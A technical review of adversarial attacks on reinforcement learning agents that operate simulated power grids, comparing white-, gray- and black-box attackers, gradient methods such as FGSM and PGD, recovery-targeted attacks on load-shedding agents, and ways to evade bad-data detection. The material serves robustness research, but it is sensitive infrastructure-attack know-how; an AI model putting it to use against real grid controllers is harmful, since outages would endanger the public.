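# White-box, gray-box and black-box attacks on reinforcement learning agents for power grids

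## Grid control agents and what an attacker may know about them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical score for what happens next, and adjusts itself to score higher. Engineers have used this method to train neural networks, called *agents*, that operate simulated power grids by switching lines, regulating voltages or, in an emergency, cutting off power to customers. Other researchers have attacked these agents, also in simulation, to find out how easily an outside attacker could push them into bad decisions.

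The attackers in these experiments differ mainly in what they know. A white-box attacker has the agent's weights, the numbers its network learned in training, and can use them to compute how the agent will respond to any input. A gray-box attacker doesn't have the weights and works on a substitute model, or *surrogate*. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs to the agent and see its outputs. If an attacker without the weights does nearly as much damage as one who has them, whoever runs the agent gains very little by keeping the weights secret.

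### How an agent runs part of a grid

Every transmission line has a thermal limit. If a line carries too much power, the metal heats up, the line sags towards the ground, and eventually an operator or automatic equipment has to disconnect it. Its load then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. Operators can't send power down a chosen line, because physics determines how it spreads over the network. They can pay generators to produce more or less, or change the network's topology (which equipment connects to which) at almost no cost. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes two kinds of topology change. Line switching disconnects or reconnects a line. Bus splitting happens inside a substation, where lines, generators and loads attach to metal busbars. Moving some of them to a second busbar turns one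 node of the network into two and reroutes the flow.

Suppose a storm has taken out one of three lines that feed a town. Line A now carries 102 per cent of its limit and line B 90 per cent. Every five minutes the agent receives an *observation*, a list of numbers that includes those two loadings (1.02 and 0.90), generator outputs, loads and switch positions. It then picks an *action*. It can do nothing, or it can move one end of line A to another busbar, which would shift some of A's flow onto B and leave both lines just under their limits. The simulator calculates the new flows and returns a *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that maps each observation to an action. Training adjusts the policy until the total reward over a run is as high as the algorithm can get it.

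The designer of an agent decides what earns reward, so a loss of 20 points can be disastrous for one agent and negligible for another. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) attacks agents whose reward at each step is a constant minus the grid's running cost, or zero in a blackout. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (Wan, Zeng and Sun, 2022) uses load-shedding agents that receive only penalties. They are penalized for the load they cut, and heavily penalized if voltages fail to recover to 95 per cent of normal within four seconds.

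Two families of algorithm produce most of these agents. A value-based agent learns a number for each action, its Q-value: the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards, where each later reward counts for a little less. With r₀, r₁, r₂ as the successive rewards and a discount factor γ slightly below 1,

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

for action a in state s. The agent takes whichever action has the highest Q-value. In a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network estimates these numbers.

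A policy-based agent outputs its choice directly, either as a probability for each action or, for equipment with continuous settings, as the setting itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works this way. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also trains a policy network, along with a value network that guides the training. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that value-based methods tend to do well on distinct actions and policy-based ones on continuous settings. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) uses a DQN variant for this reason, because its voltage agent controls transformers and capacitor banks that move in steps.

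The difference between the two kinds of network matters less to an attacker than one might expect. When the actions form a list, both kinds output one number per action, and the attack has to change which number is largest. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, found that the top Q-values of one topology agent were so close together that falsified readings could reorder them fairly easily.

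### The competitions and their simulator

Much of the research on topology agents grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of contests that the French transmission operator RTE launched in 2019. Since 2020 the contests have run on RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op. The simulator advances in five-minute steps and disconnects any line that stays overloaded too long. By default, it lets the agent alter only one substation and one line per step. The run ends when a load or generator loses its connection to the grid. The first contest used a standard test grid with 14 buses, or nodes. By spring 2020 entrants faced 36 substations and roughly 65,000 possible topology actions. A second contest that year added an opponent that attacks lines. This brought the task closer to the N-1 rule that real operators follow, which requires the grid to stay secure after any single component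 fails.

The winning entries rarely rely on a neural network alone. According to van der Sar and colleagues, almost all of them take no action until a line's loading crosses a threshold. Many then use the network to propose a handful of actions, simulate each one and carry out the best. The third-place entry in 2022 used no learning and searched through a thousand randomly chosen actions. Simulation makes an attack harder, because an attacker may change how the network ranks actions and still have the bad action rejected when it is simulated.

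### False readings and real outages

The experiments attack agents through two quite different channels.

In an *observation perturbation*, the attacker changes the readings sent to the agent but not the grid itself. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the agent acts on the false readings, and the simulator then computes the next state of the grid from the true ones. The attack can therefore cause damage only through the agent's decisions.

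In a *line-disconnection attack*, the adversary takes a real line out of service, and the agent observes the result accurately. Some of the damage would occur under any controller, however good, so Pan and colleagues limited their adversary. It could attack once every 50 steps, and only at about a sixth of the lines, after they had excluded those whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

Papers on falsified readings and papers on disconnections often cite each other as evidence that grid agents are fragile, but the two attacks test different things. Falsified readings test whether an agent still chooses good actions when its inputs are slightly wrong, while disconnections test whether it can handle emergencies that it seldom met in training. A defence against falsified readings, such as better checking of measurements, does not protect against disconnections.

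An attacker could in principle target an agent's reward, commands or model. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) concentrates on the inputs instead, because utilities keep models and reward functions in secured computer systems from which they can restore them, and commands travel over networks with high security standards. Missing and erroneous measurements, by contrast, are common on real grids even without an attack.

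### The perturbation budget and two ways to spend it

An attacker who could change the agent's observation without limit would rarely need a sophisticated method, so experimenters set a *perturbation budget*, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make to the measurements. Usually this is an L∞ limit, meaning that no single reading may change by more than ε. Other budgets limit the overall length of the change (L2) or the number of readings changed (L0).

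Perturbation budgets with similar numbers can allow changes of different sizes. Chen and colleagues allow changes of up to 0.05 in readings rescaled to a common range. Tjhay and colleagues allow each measurement to change by up to 10 per cent of its own value, so a large power flow can change a lot, but a reading of zero cannot change. They took the 10 per cent limit from an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, who wrote that state estimation, the software control rooms use to reconcile their measurements, cannot detect changes up to that size. This may not hold for every utility.

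The attacker looks for the most harmful change within the budget. The standard methods start with a loss J, a number that rises as the agent's output moves away from what the agent should do. They then use the gradient ∇J, the list of slopes showing how fast J changes with each reading. A DQN requires an extra step because it picks the highest Q-value, an all-or-nothing choice whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Attackers usually convert the Q-values into probabilities first. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) does this for game-playing agents.

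The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every reading by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

s′ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s))

Here s is the true observation and s′ is the false one. In the earlier example of lines A and B, the agent's preference for switching over waiting could be m = 3A − 2B − 1.11, where A and B are the two loadings. The agent switches when m is positive. m rises with A but falls with B, since line B would have to take the extra flow. At the true readings of A = 1.02 and B = 0.90, m = 3.06 − 1.80 − 1.11 = 0.15, so the agent switches.

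The attacker wants to lower m, so it sets J = −m, which has slopes of −3 for A and +2 for B. With ε = 0.05, FGSM lowers A to 0.97 and raises B to 0.95. This makes m = 2.91 − 1.90 − 1.11 = −0.10, so the agent waits. Line A is actually still at 102 per cent, and the simulator is counting down to disconnecting it.

FGSM finds the best possible attack on a linear formula like this one, but neural networks are nonlinear. If we add the term 50(B − 0.90)² to m, the true readings still give m = 0.15, but the FGSM readings give m = −0.10 + 0.125 = 0.025. The agent then switches despite the attack, because FGSM pushed B past the point where raising it helped the attacker.

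Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the slopes after each one:

sₖ₊₁ = Π[sₖ + α · sign(∇J(sₖ))]

Π is a projection that moves any reading outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With α = 0.02, the first step moves A to 1.00 and B to 0.92. The slope for B is then exactly zero, so B stays there. The second step moves A to 0.98. The third would move A to 0.96, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 0.97. With A at 0.97 and B at 0.92, m is −0.02 and the agent waits.

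Something similar happens on real networks. Chung and Zhang ran PGD from a random starting point for 20 steps of 0.0125, within a budget of 0.1. Only 43.9 per cent of PGD's changes ended at the budget limit, compared with 92.1 per cent of FGSM's.

An attacker can use either formula without computing the gradient on the victim agent itself. A gray-box attacker computes it on a surrogate and hopes that the resulting false readings *transfer*, meaning they also fool the victim. A black-box attacker estimates it by querying the victim with slightly altered readings.

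### Three grades of knowledge, and a muddle of labels

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge, perhaps only the ability to send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They may, for example, know the neural network's architecture but not its weights, or have data that resemble the training data. The gray-box category is broad, and NIST does not apply it consistently. It classes attacks that transfer from a substitute model as black-box when it discusses false inputs, but as gray-box when it discusses corrupted training data.

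Grid researchers use these terms even less consistently. Pan and colleagues trained their own copy of a grid agent, built an adversary against the copy and used it to attack other agents, which they call a "black-box transfer" attack. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) also uses "black-box" for an attack built with a proxy network, trained on a battery controller's past observations and actions. Wan and colleagues use the term for attacking one load-shedding agent with the weights of another. Chen and colleagues and Tjhay and colleagues use it for attackers who have no substitute and query the agent itself. *QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on a network that classifies voltage stability, not on a reinforcement learning agent. Its "gray-box" attacker sees the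 type of input and the output probabilities, and uses that feedback to improve the attack. Tjhay and colleagues call nearly the same access black-box. Li and colleagues exclude what they call black-box attacks because they consider heavy querying inefficient and easy to detect.

In these papers, a "black-box" attacker may have a simulator and time to train, an archive of old records, or a live connection to the agent. It makes more sense to compare the attacks by what each one needs than by that label.

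| What the attacker needs | White-box | Gray-box: self-trained surrogate | Gray-box: surrogate trained on logs | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| A training simulator or similar grid data | No | Yes | No | Only for a learned adversary |
| Logs of the agent's observations and actions | No | No | Yes | No |
| Live observations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
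| A channel for querying the agent | No | No | No | Yes, repeatedly |

The rest of this report uses this table to grade each study, even if the study uses a different label. The copies in Pan, Broda-Milian and Wan's experiments are all surrogates, so those attacks are gray-box. Li and colleagues' feedback attack becomes black-box.

The table omits the power to alter readings or disconnect lines, which every attacker in these studies has. This power is separate from knowledge, since someone with a perfect copy of the agent's weights may still be unable to change any measurements. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, lists an adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge as separate assumptions.

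A *learned adversary*, an attack policy trained by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's reward, is hard to classify. Pan and colleagues describe the version that trains against the victim as white-box, with access to the policy's parameters. But their diagram of the method specifies only black-box access, and the adversary learns by disconnecting lines and observing the effect, which requires no gradients from the victim. According to the table, it is black-box with a simulator. Their label still has some justification, since anyone who can run the agent in a simulator for a whole training run probably has a copy of it.

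Black-box attackers also differ in how much of the agent's output they can see. NIST separates score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees a number for each option, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final choice. Chen and Tjhay's query attacks on topology agents are score-based, but an agent in service sends out a switching command, and an intruder may never see the scores behind it.

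Few intruders would have an agent's weights, but Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are worth studying because they establish a ceiling on the risk. This is mostly right, since an agent that withstands every possible white-box attack will also withstand weaker attackers. But an experiment tries only particular attacks, and a white-box attack that does little damage may just be a poor one. Carlini and colleagues warn that some networks have misleading gradients, which cause gradient attacks to fail while query-based attacks still succeed.

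### What to compare an attack with

An agent's reward under attack means little unless it is compared with the same agent's reward without an attack, because some agents perform badly even when nobody attacks them. Pan and colleagues scored agents on a scale from −100 to 100, where an agent that never acts gets 0. One of their baseline agents, a DQN variant, scored −80.5 with no adversary. The adversary that hurt it most lowered its score to −94.1, a small drop because the score was already close to the minimum.

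The second comparison is with random noise of the same size, because grid measurements are noisy and an agent that fails under ordinary measurement error has a problem even without an attacker. In the straight-line version of the two-line example, noise drawn uniformly from ±0.05 would flip the decision about one time in twelve. With a hundred readings, the gap between noise and the attack should widen, since the effects of random changes largely cancel out while those of changes chosen using the gradient add up. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that noise succeeds less often than a white-box attack.

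Chen and colleagues' results show why attacks should be compared with random noise. On a 6-bus grid, their PPO agent averaged −0.13 unattacked, −3.11 under random noise and −5.91 under attack, so noise alone caused about half as much loss as the attack. On a 39-bus grid, a PPO agent averaged −2.91 unattacked and −15.44 under attack, but −1.72 under noise, so the noise improved its score. Without the noise figures, the two cases would have looked much more alike than they were. Even in this study, the noise and the attack are only roughly matched, because the attack formula limits the change to each reading separately, whereas the paper describes the noise by its overall length.

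Tjhay and colleagues built a different random baseline, which imitates equipment faults. One reading at a time drops to zero or is wrong by a random factor, and stays wrong for half an hour on average. An operator can use this baseline to judge whether a deliberate attack is worse than ordinary sensor faults. But a reading that drops to zero has moved by far more than 10 per cent, so the baseline can't isolate what the gradient adds at a given budget.

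Line-disconnection attacks need to be compared with an adversary that picks lines at random. In Pan and colleagues' main tests, random disconnections alone reduced the competition-winning agents' reward by more than 70 per cent.

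## Full access to the model: topology, dispatch and voltage agents

An attacker who has an agent's weights can compute its gradients and its estimate of each action's value, and can use those estimates to attack when a wrong action would do the most damage. *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on topology agents for a 14-bus and a 118-bus grid. Its abstract reports a significant loss of performance but gives no figure. A review, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), puts the loss at 32.1 per cent and adds that the attack might leave the network isolated.

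### Choosing when to attack

According to the 2023 review, Zheng and colleagues used FGSM with a cross-entropy loss. In its usual form, this loss is J = −log p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the preferred action once the attacker has converted the Q-values. Its gradient is

∇J = Σ pₐ(∇Qₐ − ∇Q₁)

where the sum runs over all the other actions. Each term points towards readings that would favour action a over action 1, and its weight is pₐ, the probability of action a.

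Suppose the agent has three actions, with Q-values of 10, 9 and 2. Their softmax probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002, so the gradient points almost entirely towards replacing the first action with the second. If the attack works, it changes the agent's decision but lowers its expected reward by only 1 point. Switching to the third action would lower it by 8 points, but the gradient hardly points that way.

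At another moment the Q-values might be 10, 4 and 2. The second action is still the most likely replacement, but choosing it now lowers the expected return by 6. Under Zheng and colleagues' timing rule, the attacker acts only at moments like this one, when the preferred action's expected future return exceeds that of every other action by more than a set threshold.

The drawback is that a harmful mistake is usually harder to cause, because the attacker must close a wider gap between Q-values with the same budget. When Q-values are closely spaced, like those of Chen and colleagues' topology agent, mistakes are easier to cause but do little harm by the agent's estimate. That estimate can be wrong if the network has learned inaccurate Q-values for a rare emergency, in which case the gap may be small even when the wrong action would black out the grid.

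### What the 10 per cent limit rests on

The 10 per cent budget that Tjhay and colleagues took from Zheng and colleagues keeps an attack hidden only if state estimation misses changes of that size, which depends on more than the size. A control room normally collects more readings than it needs to work out the state of the grid. State estimation finds the set of voltages that best fits all the readings, then checks how far each reading is from the value those voltages imply. If the mismatch is too large, bad-data detection raises an alarm.

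For a meter that is normally accurate to 1 per cent, a 10 per cent change is ten times the usual error. The false reading may well stand out if other meters measure the same flow, but it could go undetected if there are few other meters nearby. The figure of 10 per cent is therefore better treated as a convention than as a measured limit of detection.

The 10 per cent limit also makes little sense for some of the inputs. According to the review, Zheng and colleagues' attack modified line status, thermal limits and timestamps as well as loads and line flows. A line is either in or out of service, and a thermal limit is normally a stored equipment rating rather than a live measurement, so there is no reason for state estimation to tolerate a 10 per cent error in either.

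### Readings that have to agree with each other

Suppose 100 MW flows into a substation, and two lines carry away 60 MW and 40 MW. FGSM changes each reading separately, so it might lower the first to 90 MW and raise the others to 66 MW and 44 MW. The substation would then appear to send out 20 MW more than it receives, which is impossible in a real grid. Attacks on images don't have this problem, because the laws of physics don't require pixel values to be consistent with each other.

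*Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that takes these physical relationships into account. SCOPF, or security-constrained optimal power flow, is the problem of finding the cheapest way to run a grid that stays secure if a component fails. The paper tests the attack on winners' models from three L2RPN competitions, one in 2019 and two in 2020.

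Zheng and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the most harmful result. According to the review, Zeng and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that would mislead the agent, pass bad-data detection and satisfy the physical constraints. They replaced the requirement to mislead the agent with a penalty, added to the quantity being minimized, that applies while the agent still makes its original choice. This lets an optimizer trade off the size of the change against progress towards misleading the agent.

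An attacker has far fewer options if the false readings must match a physically possible state of the grid. On a 14-bus grid with known switch positions, 14 voltage magnitudes and 13 relative phase angles determine every power flow. The attacker can therefore choose only those 27 numbers freely, even if the agent reads a hundred or more values. Meters that the attacker can't alter reduce the choice further.

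The attacker also needs a model of the grid to produce consistent readings, and someone who has stolen an agent's weights may not have one. The review's classification separates white-box attackers who know only the machine-learning model from those who also know part or all of the power system. According to the review, extra constraints also make an attack slower to compute, and at some operating points there may be no attack that satisfies them all.

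It is hard to say how much an agent is protected when attacks must obey physics. The abstract describes "severe impacts" on the winners' models, while the review gives a performance loss of more than 10 per cent. Comparing that figure with Zheng and colleagues' 32.1 per cent would not isolate the effect of the physical constraints, because the two studies attacked different agents with different aims, and "more than 10 per cent" has no upper limit. A fair test would attack the same agent with and without the constraints, within the same budget. The constrained attack could never do more damage than the best unconstrained one, since the unconstrained attack could make all the same changes.

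Some evidence comes from neural networks that classify grid states as secure or insecure. The review cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which power balance, operating limits and bad-data detection made such networks harder to fool and made some operating points impossible to attack. It also cites a study by Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis in which the power-balance requirement changed the results at some operating points but had no effect once generation and load limits were in place. These networks don't control anything, so the results may not carry over to agents, but they suggest that the protection varies a lot between operating points.

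### Lost reward and voltage violations

Chung and Zhang reported physical damage as well as lost reward. Their agent is a double DQN, a variant designed to avoid the overestimated Q-values of an ordinary DQN. It controls voltages on a standard 123-bus model of a local distribution network, to which they added 20 solar installations. It makes one decision an hour, and they tested it over 50 simulated days based on three load profiles held out of training.

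Both attacks altered only the voltage readings and tried to make the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value, a more harmful goal than getting it to choose any action other than its preferred one.

| | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per day | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Voltage violations over 50 days | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Violations per hourly step | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |
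| Average reduction in Q-value | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |

FGSM reduced the agent's reward by 16.23 points a day and PGD by only 12.85, but PGD caused 81 per cent more voltage violations. Chung and Zhang attribute the violations to PGD's repeated corrections, which follow the agent's value function more closely. That would also explain why PGD reduced the Q-value more, though not its smaller effect on reward.

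The likely explanation is that the reward subtracts penalties for operating equipment and for power losses as well as for voltage deviations. FGSM may have caused more unnecessary switching or higher losses, or its violations, though fewer, may have been larger. Chung and Zhang don't break the reward down, so we can't tell which. Neither attack does the most damage on both reward and number of violations. An attack made without the weights that caused 4,000 violations on this feeder would cause more than white-box FGSM but fewer than white-box PGD.

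The budget in this experiment was also very large. The agent reads voltages as fractions of their normal value, and the permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. A budget of 0.1 lets an attacker report a normal 1.00 as 0.90 or 1.10, both far outside that range. Chung and Zhang chose the figure to challenge the agent without creating unrealistic states, but they didn't require the false voltages to be physically consistent with one another. They also didn't test random noise of the same size, which might do serious damage even without using the weights.

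Chung and Zhang report reward losses of 228 and 181 per cent. These are large partly because the unattacked score was close to zero, so they shouldn't be compared with the 32.1 per cent drop in the topology study. They also apply only to this agent, since another agent that they trained on PGD-altered readings had no violations under the same attack.

### Attacks that need a different kind of access

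Some full-access studies test attacks other than false readings. *Deep RL-based Volt-VAR Control and Attack Resiliency for DER-integrated Distribution Grids* (Kumar and Ravikumar, 2024) describes a "white-box" attack on a voltage agent for a 13-bus feeder. The attacker has the agent's weights but alters the commands it sends. Voltage violations over a day rose from 11 to 840 when the attacker changed the commands to all the equipment, and to 345 when the attacker changed only those to the battery. Limiting the commands to a preset range reduced violations to zero.

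It is hard to judge from those figures how much knowing the agent's weights helps an attacker, because anyone who can rewrite the agent's commands can harm the grid without understanding the agent. The same attack would work on a controller with no neural network.

*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025), a US national laboratory study, is similarly hard to classify. It tests a DQN that keeps voltage and frequency stable in a microgrid, a small network that can run on its own. The abstract lists the attacks but not what the attacker knows, so readers have to infer this from the methods. False data and spoofed messages require access to the agent's inputs, but an attacker could send them without knowing the weights or querying the agent, so they need less knowledge than even a black-box attack assumes.

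Reward poisoning, which falsifies the score the agent learns from, requires access to training. So does a backdoor in the usual sense, a hidden response that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a particular input. The study also combines attacks on the agent's inputs with attacks on its commands. None of these methods has to use the agent's gradients, so the results don't establish the most damage a white-box attacker could do with false readings.

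The abstract gives no figures but describes a trade-off between damage and detection. Large attacks on the sensors left the controller completely unable to observe the microgrid but were easier for operators to detect. Subtler changes evaded conventional monitoring and still degraded control significantly. A perturbation budget is meant to capture this trade-off in one number, but, as with the 10 per cent limit, an attack's size only partly determines how noticeable it is.

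### When white-box access gives a real ceiling

Only the best possible white-box attack sets a true ceiling on damage. To find it at a single step, the attacker would look for the false observation s′ that makes

Q(s, π(s′))

as low as possible. This is the value, in the true state s, of the action that the agent picks when it sees s′. A loss that only makes the preferred action less likely can miss the most harmful change even if the optimizer works perfectly. Kiernan's thesis on demand-response agents, for instance, found that combining targeted and untargeted attacks did significantly more damage than an untargeted attack alone.

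Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, targets the agent's expected return directly. The agent has a value network, or critic, and the white-box attacker uses PGD to lower the critic's estimate of future reward, raise the estimated cost of breaking grid limits, or both. The budget is again 0.1. The critic's estimates should predict damage better than a change of action does, but the attacker needs the critic's weights. Many agents use a critic only in training, so someone who copied the deployed policy might not get it.

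Another problem is that in the query-based version of the attack, for which Zhang gives the full formula, the critic evaluates the agent's action using the false readings instead of the true ones. In the earlier example, false readings that showed lines A and B badly overloaded would lower the critic's estimate even if the agent responded with a harmless action that left the real lines no worse off.

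The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the attack results measure the agent's uncertainty rather than its lost reward. Uncertainty means disagreement among several versions of the critic, and if it gets too high, the agent hands control to a conventional optimizer. Uncertainty generally rose as the attacker took more PGD steps, especially with white-box access. A stronger attack on this agent may therefore be more likely to trigger the fallback, which would limit the attack's damage in deployment.

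Even a perfect attack at each step might not do the most damage over a whole run. Q-values are based on the agent acting well from the next step onwards, which is a poor assumption if the attacker is going to strike again. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* includes an attack designed to stop a grid from recovering, which is a longer-term goal than causing a single wrong action. More generally, an attacker might accept little damage now to steer the grid into a state where the next false reading does far more. Finding the best such sequence is a reinforcement learning problem, and access to the agent's weights is not enough to solve it.

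## Load-shedding agents: an attack built on one and tried on two others

In a voltage emergency, it may be enough for an attacker to keep the agent from cutting off any load until the grid can no longer recover, which doesn't require planning an elaborate sequence of false readings. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* tests this idea. Wan, Zeng and Sun built the attack using the weights of one load-shedding agent, then tried it on two others without using their weights.

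### Cutting load to save the voltage

A short circuit pulls down the voltage around it. The voltage should return to normal once protective equipment clears the fault, but it may not if many homes are running air conditioning. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that air-conditioner motors can stall during the dip and hold the voltage down for several seconds afterwards. Under-voltage load shedding disconnects some customers so that the rest of the grid can recover.

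Utilities usually shed load with relays, each of which monitors the voltage at one substation and disconnects load there if the voltage stays too low. The relays don't coordinate, so they may cut off more load than necessary. Huang and colleagues trained a DQN to coordinate shedding at several substations. It earned a higher reward than the relays in 92 per cent of 462 simulated emergencies.

According to *Undervoltage Load Shedding*, a reliability standard that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation adopted in 2015, the failure of one component can compromise a scheme that gathers readings from several locations and controls load shedding centrally. Such a failure is unlikely to affect a scheme in which each location acts on its own voltage. A trained agent controls shedding centrally, so an attacker who alters its inputs can affect every substation it controls.

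### Seven readings and three agents

Wan and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' open-source simulator and a standard 39-bus test grid. In the original version of this task, air-conditioner motors make up half the load at buses 4, 7 and 18. The agent acts every tenth of a second. Most training runs include a short circuit lasting 0.05 or 0.08 seconds.

The agents in the attack study read seven quantities: the voltages at buses 4, 7, 8 and 18, and the percentage of load still connected at buses 4, 7 and 18. Each agent's network receives the latest few sets of readings together, because a single set can't show whether a voltage is rising or falling.

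The DQN agent can shed either 20 per cent of the load or nothing at each of the three controlled buses, which gives it eight possible actions. The SAC and PPO agents can shed any share from zero to 50 per cent at each bus.

The reward also comes from Huang and colleagues. After the fault clears, voltages should reach 0.8 of normal within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. With the weights from the original task, the reward at each step is

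r = 260 ΣΔV − 150 ΣΔP − 3u

Here ΔV is how far each bus's voltage falls below that standard, written as a negative number, and ΔP is the load shed at each bus. The last term, u, penalizes attempts to shed load at a bus that has none left. If any bus is still below 0.95 more than four seconds after the fault, the agent receives a reward of −1,000 for that step instead.

The agent loses 13 points per step if a single bus has a voltage of 0.85 one second after the fault, but 1,000 if the bus is at that voltage after four seconds. An attack that delays recovery past the four-second limit therefore lowers the score far more than one that only makes the agent wasteful.

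### Aiming for no load shedding

An untargeted attack is meant to change the agent's action to any other action. Suppose the SAC agent is about to shed 20 per cent of the load at bus 4. If false readings raise this to 40 per cent, the attack has changed the action and more customers lose power than necessary, but the voltage still recovers. If they lower it to zero, the motors stay stalled and the voltage stays low.

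Wan and colleagues call their attacks "recovery-targeted" because they aim for the second outcome. In principle, the attacker would calculate the most harmful action at each moment. To avoid that calculation, they set the target to no load shedding throughout. The loss is then the distance between the agent's action and the target:

J(s′) = ‖π(s′) − a₀‖

where π(s′) is the action the agent takes on seeing the false readings s′, and a₀ means shedding nothing at any bus. The attacker wants this distance to be small, so FGSM here moves the readings in the direction that lowers J instead of raising it. A further function keeps the false voltages and loads within physical limits.

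Chung and Zhang's attacks on a voltage agent also targeted a specific action, the one with the lowest Q-value. That action depends on the victim's estimates and can change with every observation. An attacker can instead choose "no load shedding" from a general understanding of voltage emergencies, and can use the same target against an agent whose weights are secret. But shedding no load is not always the worst action. If the voltage is already recovering without help, it is the correct action, and forcing the agent to take it causes no harm.

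### White-box results on the SAC agent

Wan and colleagues tested five methods against the SAC agent, each in an untargeted and a recovery-targeted version. I-FGSM repeats FGSM in smaller steps. MI-FGSM adds momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients so that the steps don't swing back and forth. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, repeatedly finds and changes the two inputs that most influence the action. MJSMA is their own version of JSMA with momentum.

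The bad-recovery ratio in the table measures how much of the time the voltage is below the recovery standard.

| Method | Untargeted: average reward | Untargeted: bad-recovery ratio | Recovery-targeted: average reward | Recovery-targeted: bad-recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −2,301 | 0.007 | −2,301 | 0.007 |
| FGSM | −5,778 | 0.009 | −17,202 | 0.269 |
| I-FGSM | −5,719 | 0.009 | −27,158 | 0.394 |
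| MI-FGSM | −7,114 | 0.009 | −22,988 | 0.369 |
| JSMA | −9,538 | 0.009 | −23,471 | 0.362 |
| MJSMA | −9,539 | 0.009 | −23,461 | 0.361 |

Plain FGSM made the agent's score about two and a half times as bad, but the voltage recovered almost as quickly as it did without an attack. Recovery was almost as quick under all five untargeted attacks, so the drop in reward must have come mainly from something else, such as deeper voltage dips or unnecessary load shedding.

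The recovery-targeted attacks kept the voltage below the standard for 27 to 39 per cent of the time. The strongest, I-FGSM, made the score almost 12 times as bad. If the penalty for late recovery was still 1,000 points, the extra loss is roughly equal to 25 steps at the full penalty. The score therefore depends heavily on how long the voltage stayed low after the four-second limit, and a score 12 times as bad doesn't necessarily mean that the grid's condition was 12 times as bad.

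Repeating FGSM in smaller steps increased the reward lost to the recovery-targeted attack by about two-thirds. It made the untargeted attack very slightly weaker, since better optimization helps little when the objective is wrong.

All ten attacks changed the observations by the same average amount, 0.060, but their L∞ budgets could differ because the study measures size with the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all the inputs. JSMA concentrates its changes on a few inputs, so it can move each of them much further than FGSM does. The comparison also leaves out random noise, which alone might cause part of the loss under the untargeted attacks.

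JSMA was also slow, taking nearly 0.08 seconds per step, compared with 0.003 or less for the FGSM methods. If the agent acts every tenth of a second, that would leave the attacker little time to intercept the readings and deliver the false ones.

Wan and colleagues propose a defence that replaces the newest set of readings with the older set that differs from it most, because they expect an attacker to alter the newest set most. Under recovery-targeted I-FGSM, the defence improved the SAC agent's score from −27,158 to −8,709 and lowered the bad-recovery ratio from 0.394 to 0.159. Without an attack, the defence worsened the score only slightly, to −2,415.

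### The same attacks on DQN and PPO

In the gray-box tests, the SAC agent serves as the surrogate. The attacker computes the gradients on it and sends the resulting false readings to a different agent.

Wan and colleagues report that the recovery-targeted attacks worsened the DQN's average reward by 8.46 times and PPO's by 3.71 times. The bad-recovery ratio rose by 27 percentage points for the DQN and 15 for PPO, compared with an average of about 34 for the white-box versions on SAC.

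The word "times" is ambiguous here. For SAC, the study describes the average effect as about nine times, which matches the increase in the loss, but the strongest attacks as more than ten times, which matches the ratio of the attacked score to the unattacked one. The DQN's score under attack could therefore be 8.46 or 9.46 times its normal score. Either way, the DQN did worse than PPO.

The two JSMA methods transferred to the other two agents better than the three FGSM methods, even though the two groups had done about equally well on SAC, the surrogate. I-FGSM, the best attack on SAC, was in the group that transferred less well.

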